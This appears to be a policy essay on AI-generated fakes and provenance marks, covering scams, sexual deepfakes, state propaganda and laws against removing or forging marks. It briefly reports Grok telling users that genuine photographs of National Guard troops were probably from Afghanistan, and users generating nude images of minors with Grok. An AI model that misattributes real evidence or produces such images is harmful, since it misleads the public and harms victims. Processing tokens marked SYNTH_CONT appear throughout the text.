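The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints involving AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million, or about $40,000 per complaint, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026). iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* attributes $632 million of the losses to investment scams. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) treats the total as a minimum. Victims may not know that the scammer used AI, and many never complain.

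Marks do little to stop these crimes. A cloned voice on the phone has no manifest, and a frightened parent won't run a watermark detector during the call. In 2025 victims reported losing over $5 million to AI-related "distress" scams, which include calls in the cloned voice of a relative in trouble. Businesses lost over $30 million to AI-assisted scams in which criminals impersonated executives or others by email or voice.

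Police can arrest scammers abroad if the local authorities cooperate. In 2025 the FBI contributed to about 175 arrests in India through 13 joint operations. One operation led to six arrests over a call centre in Noida, near Delhi, linked to more than 600 American victims and losses of $48.7 million. That year Americans made over 80,000 complaints about the kinds of scams that call centres run, with losses above $2.9 billion.

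That works out to roughly one arrest in India for every 460 complaints and every $17 million lost. These ratios don't give a scammer's chance of arrest, because the complaints also concern groups in other countries and one scammer can have hundreds of victims. An arrest may also not lead to punishment. Still, the figures might not worry a scammer much.

American enforcement has grown since then. In November the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had acted against more than 800 defendants since March and had assisted raids in over ten countries. The FBI's director said that an operation against scam centres had seized nearly $17 billion. These totals cover scams of every kind, and some of the 800 defendants have only been charged. Still, seizures on this scale take away the profits of people who may never stand trial.

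Individual cases show that whether penalties reach an offender depends heavily on location. A Florida man used AI to imitate a popular streamer's voice and defrauded investors of about $260,000 in cryptocurrency. He received 47 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison* (2026). Foreigners can also be punished. Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail* reports that a Ukrainian developer who ran an AI service for faking identity documents spent a year in American custody before a judge allowed him to return home.

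Banks can intervene without finding the scammer. In 2025 an FBI team asked banks to freeze transfers in 3,900 cases, and the banks froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at risk, or 58 per cent. One freeze can also protect later victims. In March the team had a bank account frozen after a pensioner in Missouri sent more than $1.3 million to it. When a city government in Oregon sent $6 million to the same account in April, the receiving bank recognised the problem and the money could be recalled.

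The 58 per cent figure covers only cases in which the team acted, and the money at risk in those cases was about 6 per cent of the $20.9 billion in losses reported to the centre that year. It is still much better evidence of protection than any available for marks. Provenance could help banks at one point, when a new customer sends a photograph of an identity document. A bank might ask for a photograph with a signed camera record, which would make a generated document harder to use, but few customers could supply one yet.

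### The maker of non-consensual intimate images

A fake intimate image can humiliate its victim even when everyone knows it is fake, so an accurate AI label does little for her. The person who makes it may want revenge, money or sexual gratification, or to impress his friends. He needs almost no skill. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, describes a service that asks for an email address, needs only an ordinary portrait and makes the first few images for free.

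The most direct legal response is to punish the conduct. The US Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images, including AI-generated ones, of an identifiable person without their consent. The maximum sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child.

James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, was the first person convicted under the Act. The Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* says that he harassed at least six women between December 2024 and June 2025, using real and AI-generated images. He sent fake videos of one woman to her co-workers. He threatened to release fake images of other women unless their mothers sent him nude photographs of themselves. He also made sexual images using the faces of local boys.

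Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based models on his phone. Some of them may have added marks, but he needed only one that didn't. Marks would have made little difference anyway, because he sent the images to people who knew the victims, and one victim could see for herself that they were fake.

Strahler was also easy to find. Beck reports in *Fake Images and Real Victims* that the police questioned him two days after a woman complained, and that he admitted sending her the messages. They arrested him and served him with an order to stay away from her. Three months later, her colleagues began to receive the images. Being identified, arrested and served with a court order had not stopped him, and he continued until his federal arrest in June 2025.

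Cole (2026) reported in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that a judge sentenced Strahler to 15 years in September 2026. He had admitted one count under the Take It Down Act, so at least 12 of those years came from his other offences, which included cyberstalking and producing obscene images of children. Most of his harassment also took place before the Act existed. The case therefore provides very little evidence about whether the Act deters people.

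Prosecutors have charged at least two more men under the Act. One, from New Jersey, allegedly posted AI-generated videos of famous women on a page that received at least 2.1 million visits. The FBI identified him by matching his profile picture to his driving-licence records. The other, a 20-year-old from Texas, allegedly published about 113 albums showing at least 50 women, and his accounts had over 1.5 million views. Neither case had been proven when Beck described them.

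These men were either persistent or prolific. Beck thinks it is unclear how well the Act will work against someone who makes a few images of a former partner or a classmate. Such a person is often easy to identify, since the victim may know who holds a grudge, but the police have to take up the case. Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) quotes experts who say these prosecutions are becoming harder.

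Courts may also be lenient. In October 2026 the first person sentenced under Australia's federal deepfake law avoided jail, although he had made and distributed explicit images of a teenage girl. The judge found he had no malicious motive, according to IBTimes UK's *Australian Man Who Made Deepfake Porn of Teenage Girl Avoids Jail* (2026). A conviction without prison can still deter people with a job and a reputation to lose, if they expect the police to catch them.

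The Take It Down Act also requires platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. Fingerprints suit this task because a platform can search for copies of a reported image without help from the person who made it. Of the three kinds of mark, only fingerprints work here regardless of which generator the offender used. However, a small edit may defeat an exact match, and the platform's search does not cover other sites.

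Critics fear that the same deadline will lead platforms to delete lawful material. Miers, in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that these images cause serious harm but calls the Act a weapon of mass censorship. A platform that has two days to decide and faces a penalty for leaving an unlawful image online has good reason to remove anything doubtful.

Authorities have also gone after websites. In June 2026 the US government seized two sites that published fake sexual images of famous women, and French police arrested a man in Nice who had allegedly helped to run them. The American campaign group NCOSE welcomed these as the first domain seizures under the Act in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*. Johnson (2026) reports in *FBI, French authorities seize deepfake CSAM-for-sale websites* that in October the FBI and French authorities seized two more sites,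 which carried child sexual abuse material and deepfakes, and arrested a suspected administrator aged 25. Cross-border cooperation is easier to secure for these crimes than for political deception.

### Banning the tool

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has also banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent. The ban covers providers whose systems have this purpose. It also covers a general image generator if such images are a reasonably foreseeable result that people can reproduce without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The rule for general generators could apply to a product like Grok, whose users created thousands of nude images of people, including minors, earlier in 2026.

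The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to Jarovsky. As with the fines for missing marks, the higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small companies. A small company with a turnover of €2 million a year from software that undresses people in photographs could be fined at most €140,000. An order to take the product off the market would hurt the company much more.

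A professional user breaks the ban only if he uses a system for the purpose of making such images. The Act probably doesn't cover a teenager who makes a fake nude from a classmate's photograph, because it exempts personal use, so his punishment depends on national criminal law. A separate EU directive requires member states to make non-consensual deepfakes a crime by June 2027.

Early compliance was poor. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported on 3 December, one day after the ban began, that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short to judge a law, but the authorities may not be ready to enforce it. *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that 81 members of the European Parliament had warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper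 enforcement framework.

A ban on tools can also cover too much. Minnesota passed a law against nudification technology, and xAI, the maker of Grok, sued to block it. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) has no sympathy for the apps or the company but argues that the law is ridiculously broad and almost certainly unconstitutional. The EU's test of purpose and safeguards is narrower, though deciding which safeguards are adequate will be hard.

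Companies that the tools depend on can act sooner than a court. In July 2026 San Francisco's city attorney demanded that Apple and Google remove 13 nudification apps from their stores. In May 2025 MrDeepfakes, then the best-known site for fake sexual videos, closed after a service provider dropped it. That same month payment companies pressured Civitai, a site where people share image models, into banning models of real people. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face, a much larger host, according to the news site 404 Media. As with Britain's blocks on pirate sites, closing one route may achieve little while the others stay open.

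### The state influence operation

Young and colleagues expect advanced attackers, such as those working for nation states, to be able to undermine manifests, watermarks and fingerprints, even when companies use the best available versions. They also describe an attack that overloads a checking service shortly before a disinformation campaign, so that people can't verify anything when it matters most. They base this expectation on known attacks and don't name a state that has done it.

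States have seldom needed to remove marks themselves. Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign, publishes fake news reports and sends them to journalists. The research groups CheckFirst and Reset Tech found that it made 587 separate items in the eight months to May 2025, compared with 230 in an earlier one-year period. They traced some images to Flux, an image generator from Black Forest Labs that has open-weight versions. The company told Wired magazine that its safeguards included provenance metadata, but platforms can easily strip that metadata from any image, including propaganda.

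In that campaign, 13 TikTok accounts collected three million views before TikTok limited their reach. Bluesky suspended 65 per cent of the fake accounts the researchers had found there, while X did much less. Platforms could act without finding a mark on any picture because the accounts behaved alike.

Sanctions have not stopped such work. In December 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation that it linked to Russian military intelligence. The Treasury said the centre maintained at least 100 websites and had built its own server for AI tools because foreign hosting companies might block it. In September 2025 the security firm Recorded Future reported that a network supported by the centre had added at least 200 fake news sites since March. The network wrote its articles with its own uncensored versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models,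 so no AI company could close its account.

In December 2025, the EU sanctioned John Mark Dougan, the American in Moscow who is believed to run the network. An asset freeze and a travel ban do little to a man who already lives in Russia, protected by the government he works for. The network might have grown even faster without the sanctions, but nobody can measure that.

Indictments have had more effect on helpers whom prosecutors can reach. In September 2024 American prosecutors charged two employees of RT, Russia's state broadcaster, with secretly channelling nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company that published political videos. The employees were in Russia and had little to fear, but the company soon stopped operating and YouTube removed its channel. Sanctions and indictments also give platforms and journalists an official account of who is behind a site, which a provenance mark can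 rarely provide.

### The person who discredits genuine footage

In June 2025 the San Francisco Chronicle published photographs of National Guard troops sleeping on floors in Los Angeles, where President Trump had sent them during protests. The photographs embarrassed the government, and some people online called them fake. Users who asked Grok got answers suggesting that the pictures probably came from Afghanistan in 2021. These claims cast doubt on the photographs without anyone having to forge a mark or alter a file.

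Someone who denies genuine evidence may want to escape blame or protect a politician he supports. A reversal attack, such as running the photograph through an AI editor, could make his denial more convincing, but it takes no effort to just say "that's AI," as President Trump did about the White House window video. He may speak under his own name and still face no penalty, because lying about a photograph is usually legal, especially in the United States, unless it defames the photographer or forms part of a fraud.

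Marks can help here without any penalty. A newspaper that has the signed original, like a broadcaster with signed footage, can use it to answer a specific accusation without having to find or prosecute anybody. This evidence won't persuade everyone, and a determined sceptic can cite the attack on Google's Pixel phones against it.

The main obstacle is that few photographs have a signed original, though California's rule for new cameras and phones should help from 2028. A ban on false AI marks, like China's, wouldn't cover a person who lies without adding a mark. The gatekeepers best placed to help are the publisher, who can keep the original, and the platform, which can display the original's credentials beside the disputed copy.

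### Comparing the seven

The ratings below are judgements about December 2026. "Low" means that most adversaries of that type could carry on much as before, "medium" that marks or law would stop or expose a fair number of them, and "high" that they would stop or expose most. The careless reposter counts as stopped if viewers still see where the clip came from. Evidence is thinnest on deterrence, because nobody can count the people who decided against an offence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also found, in an international review of AI safety, that AI scams and fake intimate images are well documented but that there is little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

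| Actor | What marks add | What law adds | What the two add together | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless reposter | Medium: watermarks often survive reposting, but platforms labelled only 14 to 67 per cent of AI content in Indicator's 2026 test | Low: most laws exempt private users | Potentially high: a duty on platforms would make them keep and show the marks | Moderate: California's duty begins in January |
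| Commercial content farm | Low: a farm can use an unmarked model | Low: it can operate from another country | Medium: marks help platforms find farms and cut off their income | High: the YouTube case involved two channels and a platform's own rules |
| Identifiable political campaign | Low: a campaign can comply with a tiny label | Medium: it can be found and fined, but courts have struck down some laws | Medium to high for disclosure, lower for deception | Moderate: labelled fakes still influenced people in experiments |
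| Overseas scam group | Very low: victims of a phone call have nothing to check | Low to medium: arrests are few, but seizures are large | Little more than law alone: bank freezes work without marks | Moderate: the totals are solid but mostly not specific to AI |
| Maker of intimate images | Low: a label doesn't undo the harm, though fingerprints find copies | Medium: prosecutors have won convictions and seized sites, but most of the banned tools stayed online | Medium: fingerprints help platforms meet their duty to remove copies | High: nobody has measured deterrence, and the EU ban is three days old |
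| State influence operation | Very low: Young and colleagues expect states to defeat all three kinds of mark | Low: a sanctioned network kept growing, though a domestic partner closed | Low: platforms achieve more by detecting coordinated accounts | Moderate: it might have grown faster without sanctions |
| Person discrediting genuine footage | Medium where a signed original exists, otherwise very low | Very low: most such lies are legal | Medium in time: a duty on device makers would make signed originals common | High: that duty starts in 2028, and denials may work even against signed footage |

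## Should the law punish removal, false marking or the companies in between?

Most current laws put duties on AI companies and platforms and leave people like Leo alone. Legislators who want to go further could punish people who remove marks, people who knowingly add false ones, or people who sell tools for doing either. They could also penalize gatekeepers for failing to add, keep or check marks. All four approaches could hurt people who haven't deceived anyone.

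*How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) quotes a scenario that is useful for testing all three options. A documentary filmmaker uses editing software that supports C2PA because her distributors require it. She entered her name, email address and country during setup, and by default the software attaches her account details to every file she exports. By chance, she films managers confronting workers who are trying to organise, and she decides to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad. In the original scenario, she doesn't know that her name is in the file. Suppose instead that a friend warns her and she strips the manifest before sending the clip. She has then deliberately removed the provenance mark from a genuine clip.

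### People who remove marks

A removal ban targets the person who decides to hide where a fake came from. It could also apply where no other law does. A fake video of a flood, for example, defames nobody and may not defraud anyone. But a prosecutor would have to prove that the file once carried a mark, that the defendant removed it, and that he did so for a forbidden reason. The first two are hard to prove from a stripped copy alone.

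Fábrega and colleagues object that such bans could criminalise ordinary activities. Compressing an image can remove a watermark, and so can translating a text or running it through software that tidies the spaces. Researchers also have to remove watermarks to test how robust they are. Fábrega and colleagues compare the danger to that of overbroad computer crime laws, which have discouraged research that would improve online security.

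Requiring proof of an intent to deceive would protect someone who compresses a holiday photograph, but a broadly worded requirement could still cover harmless removals. Ohio's bill covered people who remove a mark to conceal that AI generated the content. Someone writing in a second language might do that because she expects readers to look down on AI help, a worry Masnick raises about labels that lump all uses of AI together. A researcher testing a detector also wants to conceal the AI origin, even if only from the detector. A better test would be whether the person meant to mislead others about what the content shows, for gain or to cause harm.

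The filmmaker passes that test because she is hiding her identity, not what happened. She would still depend on a fair court. China bans "malicious" removal without defining the word, so officials embarrassed by a video could easily decide that stripping its manifest was malicious.

A research exemption would give researchers more certainty than an intent test alone, since the threat of a lawsuit can deter someone who would eventually win. The exemption shouldn't be limited to universities, because a camera owner or an independent researcher may be the first to find a flaw. It should also cover publishing the method, even though someone else might turn that method into an app.

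The narrow intent test and the exemption would answer most of the objection in principle. But deliberate removal would still be hard to distinguish from accidental loss, so convictions would probably be rare. Removal may be more useful as evidence of intent when prosecutors charge someone with the deception itself.

### People who add false marks

The case for punishing false marks is stronger than the case for punishing removal. Compression doesn't accidentally add a camera signature to a picture, and a forger has to leave the signature in the file for the forgery to work. Punishing forgery also protects everyone who relies on honest credentials. The prosecutor would have to prove that the mark was false, that the defendant added it or had someone else add it, and that the defendant knew it was false.

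One likely error is blaming the wrong person. The World Privacy Forum's 2025 report *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* quotes a warning in the specification for identity assertions, the optional part of a manifest that names a person. An attacker could try to copy a valid assertion from one file into another to attribute illegal content to someone who had never seen it. The specification tells designers to prevent this, but a court should still want more evidence than a name in a manifest. A company's watermark isn't enough either, because forgers can copy watermarks too.

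Companies also make honest mistakes. The World Privacy Forum describes a media company that announced it had verified a video using Content Credentials, then had to admit that a social media user had edited in older, unrelated footage. A law that punished only those who knew their claim was false would protect that company.

As critics can point out, fraud and defamation laws often cover the serious cases already. But the jury acquitted the consultant behind the fake Biden calls even though he had admitted arranging them. A charge of false marking would have raised a simpler question, as the case against his phone carrier did. Such a charge wouldn't help against someone who misleads people with accurate marks, such as the politician's ally who used AI to erase a pebble.

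This option spares the filmmaker because she added nothing false. The law would need to define a pseudonym as a false mark only if it impersonates somebody.

### People who sell the tools

A seller of tools for removing or forging marks can supply thousands of people who couldn't do either themselves. It also has to advertise, so the authorities can find it more easily than its customers. To punish the seller, they would have to prove that it designed or marketed the tool mainly for defeating marks, and preferably also that it knew customers would use the tool to deceive.

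A ban on removal is difficult to word because ordinary software also removes marks. The World Privacy Forum mentions a large content delivery network (a company that stores and serves images for other websites) that discards existing Content Credentials whenever a customer turns off its preservation setting. A loosely worded ban could cover that setting, as well as the program the filmmaker used. If the law let her strip the manifest but banned the program, she would be in the same position as the film teacher who may copy a clip from a DVD but can't buy the software to do it.

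Critics will also say that the code spreads despite a ban, as the code for breaking the DVD lock did, though a watermark remover may need updates that a banned seller can't provide. The ban makes most sense for tools and services that add false camera signatures, which have few honest uses outside research. A seller of metadata removers should be liable only for promoting them as a way to deceive. Some sellers would escape liability by rewording their advertisements, but that seems better than taking the tool away from people who need it for their safety.

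### The companies in between

The companies in between are the easiest targets to find and test. An inspector can upload a marked file, download it and check whether the mark survived, without proving what anyone intended. The audits by Indicator and the Washington Post found that many marks disappear or go unread at this stage. A fair rule would base liability on whether the company could reasonably have read and kept the mark, since even a careful platform will fail with some formats and attacks.

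Broad duties can lead companies to label too much. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text*, the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 required labels on deepfakes even when nobody meant to deceive. In EBU's *European media call on the Commission to refrain from unhelpful labelling obligations* (2026), public and private broadcasters objected that the draft's definition of a deepfake would cause "systematic over-labelling of trusted media content". Broadcasters have an interest in lighter rules, but labels did make people doubt true claims in an experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues.

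The duties may also favour large firms. Engineers told the World Privacy Forum that adding C2PA to a product takes considerable work and a long-term commitment to maintenance. Adobe paid $27,000 for its seat on the C2PA steering committee, a large sum for a small developer. As of July 2025, C2PA had published very little about who managed its trust list or how it tested applicants. One camera maker planned to offer its C2PA feature only to selected media outlets, through a separate licence.

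California exempts small platforms, which spares them the cost of compliance but doesn't help a small camera or software maker whose signatures the large platforms won't recognise. Regulators could require open criteria for the trust list, a right of appeal and low fees for small applicants.

Susser and colleagues consider it necessary for checkers to treat a missing mark as suspicious in order to deter removal, but this might do more harm to unmarked work. In a March 2025 post, WITNESS expected that much online content would always lack traceable provenance. Even signed pictures can look suspicious if their certificates aren't on the trust list. A researcher who had used C2PA on an election observation mission told the World Privacy Forum that the resulting warnings of "unknown" origin would confuse people and cause distrust.

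Supporters reply that a manifest can be Well-Formed or Valid without being Trusted. That helps the election observer but not the filmmaker, whose clip has no manifest. The treatment of her clip depends on the platform's legal duties. A platform that only has to read and keep the marks it receives, as in California, has little reason to penalise unmarked files. If it could also be fined for failing to detect unmarked AI content, its easiest defence might be to treat every unmarked file as suspect. The law could forbid platforms to demote or remove content merely because it lacks a mark, though outsiders would struggle to detect a breach in a ranking system.

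### Can provenance protect a source?

Stripping the manifest may not keep the filmmaker anonymous. If her software also stored a copy in a database, someone could use a watermark or fingerprint to find it. C2PA acknowledges in its assessment of possible harms, quoted by the World Privacy Forum, that such a search can find earlier versions containing information the user has deleted. Requiring platforms to recover lost manifests would help viewers trace a clip that someone reposted carelessly, but it could also reattach the filmmaker's name to her clip.

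The standard lets people redact some information, such as a location, but not the record of edits. The manifest still shows that something was redacted and usually what type of information it was. WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, as quoted by Masnick, warns that even without a name, someone could work out a photographer's movements by combining the times, places and device details in months of published pictures. It also warns that a government could require journalists to register their identities before their work could carry valid credentials, which would need no change to the standard.

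C2PA's supporters point to the specifications, which call for creators to control whether a manifest includes personal details, and to the accompanying guidance, which says products must get creators' clear consent before collecting data. One of the main drafters told the World Privacy Forum that critics should judge the specification separately from the products that use it. That is fair to the drafters, but it doesn't help the filmmaker, whose software attached her name by default. In *Privacy for C2PA signers*, Paquin (2026) offers a more practical reply, describing ways to sign with anything from a pseudonym to full anonymity. He gives the example of a photographer who documents human rights abuses and wants to disclose only the news agency she works for.

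WITNESS supports provenance. It helped to lead C2PA's early work on threats and harms, and when it launched its report in July 2026, it called for technology that authenticates content while protecting the people who make it. Two of its staff recommend in *Human Rights In Standards* (Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory, 2025) that oversight continue after a standard is finished. A law that requires companies to mark content should therefore specify what the mark must leave out. It could forbid companies to include a person's identity by default, and require the operators of any database used to recover manifests to delete personal details when the person asks.

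### Free speech

American constitutional law limits how far such laws can go. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Christopher Kohls, who had made an AI parody of Kamala Harris, challenged AB 2839, a California law on deceptive election media. The law allowed anyone who received such content to sue, and it protected satire only if it carried a disclaimer. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck the law down in *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025).

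Mendez accepted that deepfakes threaten elections and that California had a compelling interest in regulating them. But because the law singled out speech by its content, the state had to use the least restrictive means, and it hadn't shown that fact-checking, public education or narrower laws would fail. Mendez also wrote that a compulsory label "would kill the joke", and in many videos the required disclaimer would have filled the entire screen.

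After Mendez first blocked the law in 2024, a supporter of such rules told the Los Angeles Times (*Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads*, 2024) that 20 states required labels on manipulated advertisements and that California's rule on text size was unusual. The final order weakens that reply, because Mendez found that dropping the size rule wouldn't save the disclaimer. The law would still single out satire while leaving more harmful deception unlabelled. Fábrega and colleagues report a more general defence of labels, the FCC's tentative conclusion in 2024 that disclosing AI in political advertisements would serve free speech by helping voters to judge them.

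The order also complicates the intent test. Mendez wrote that an intent to deceive is not enough, because the Constitution protects even some knowing lies. The exceptions, such as fraud, typically require a specific harm or a material benefit to the speaker. An American ban on removing or forging marks would therefore be safer if it required such a harm or benefit as well as intent. Mendez suggested similar limits for election laws, such as covering only lies about when and where to vote, or allowing only candidates who suffered actual harm to sue.

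This is one trial judge's decision, and it bars enforcement only against the people who sued. The judge also didn't consider hidden marks that AI companies add. Those should be easier to defend than a visible label on someone's own video, since they don't interrupt the message.

The companion ruling on platforms is even narrower. Legal Newsline reported that it applied only to X and Rumble and left the free speech question open. The law at issue would have required platforms to remove election deepfakes that users reported, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). Preserving a mark is a much smaller demand than removing a post, but platforms could still argue that federal law protects them from both.

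### Making signers pay

A signer could also be liable for a false statement it should have prevented. No one seems to have proposed this in detail for Content Credentials, but the rules on cheques and caller ID suggest who might sue.

The insurer that paid $2,000 for the imaginary dent has the clearest claim. It could recover the money from the camera maker if it relied on the signature and the maker hadn't fixed a known flaw. It could recover only part of the money if it hadn't checked whether the certificate was still valid. A flaw that allowed a thousand such claims would expose the maker to $2 million in liability, giving it a financial reason to test its cameras.

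Someone falsely shown at a riot in a forged picture could sue for the damage to his reputation. He would mainly sue the forger, but the camera maker might also be liable if it knew about the flaw and let its cameras keep signing. Honest camera owners may also have a claim if the maker's carelessness forces it to revoke their certificates. They would lose a feature they paid for and could ask for a repair or a partial refund.

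People who only saw the picture should leave legal action to a regulator. Mendez criticised AB 2839 for letting almost anyone sue, because that invited malicious lawsuits.

C2PA's defenders have unintentionally given an argument for this kind of liability. The drafter interviewed by the World Privacy Forum said that most of the forgeries researchers had produced came from faulty products, not from the specification. If so, the company that built the product should pay. Where the specification permits the flaw, having followed it should count in the maker's favour, but it shouldn't excuse a danger the maker already knew about.

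The press freedom group could check the filmmaker's clip, remove anything that identifies her and publish it under its own signature, much as Paquin's news agency vouches for a photographer it doesn't name. Viewers could then hold the group responsible, and the filmmaker would stay anonymous. The group should be liable if it lied about checking the clip. If it also had to pay for every honest mistake, a small organisation might decide it couldn't afford to publish footage from anonymous sources.
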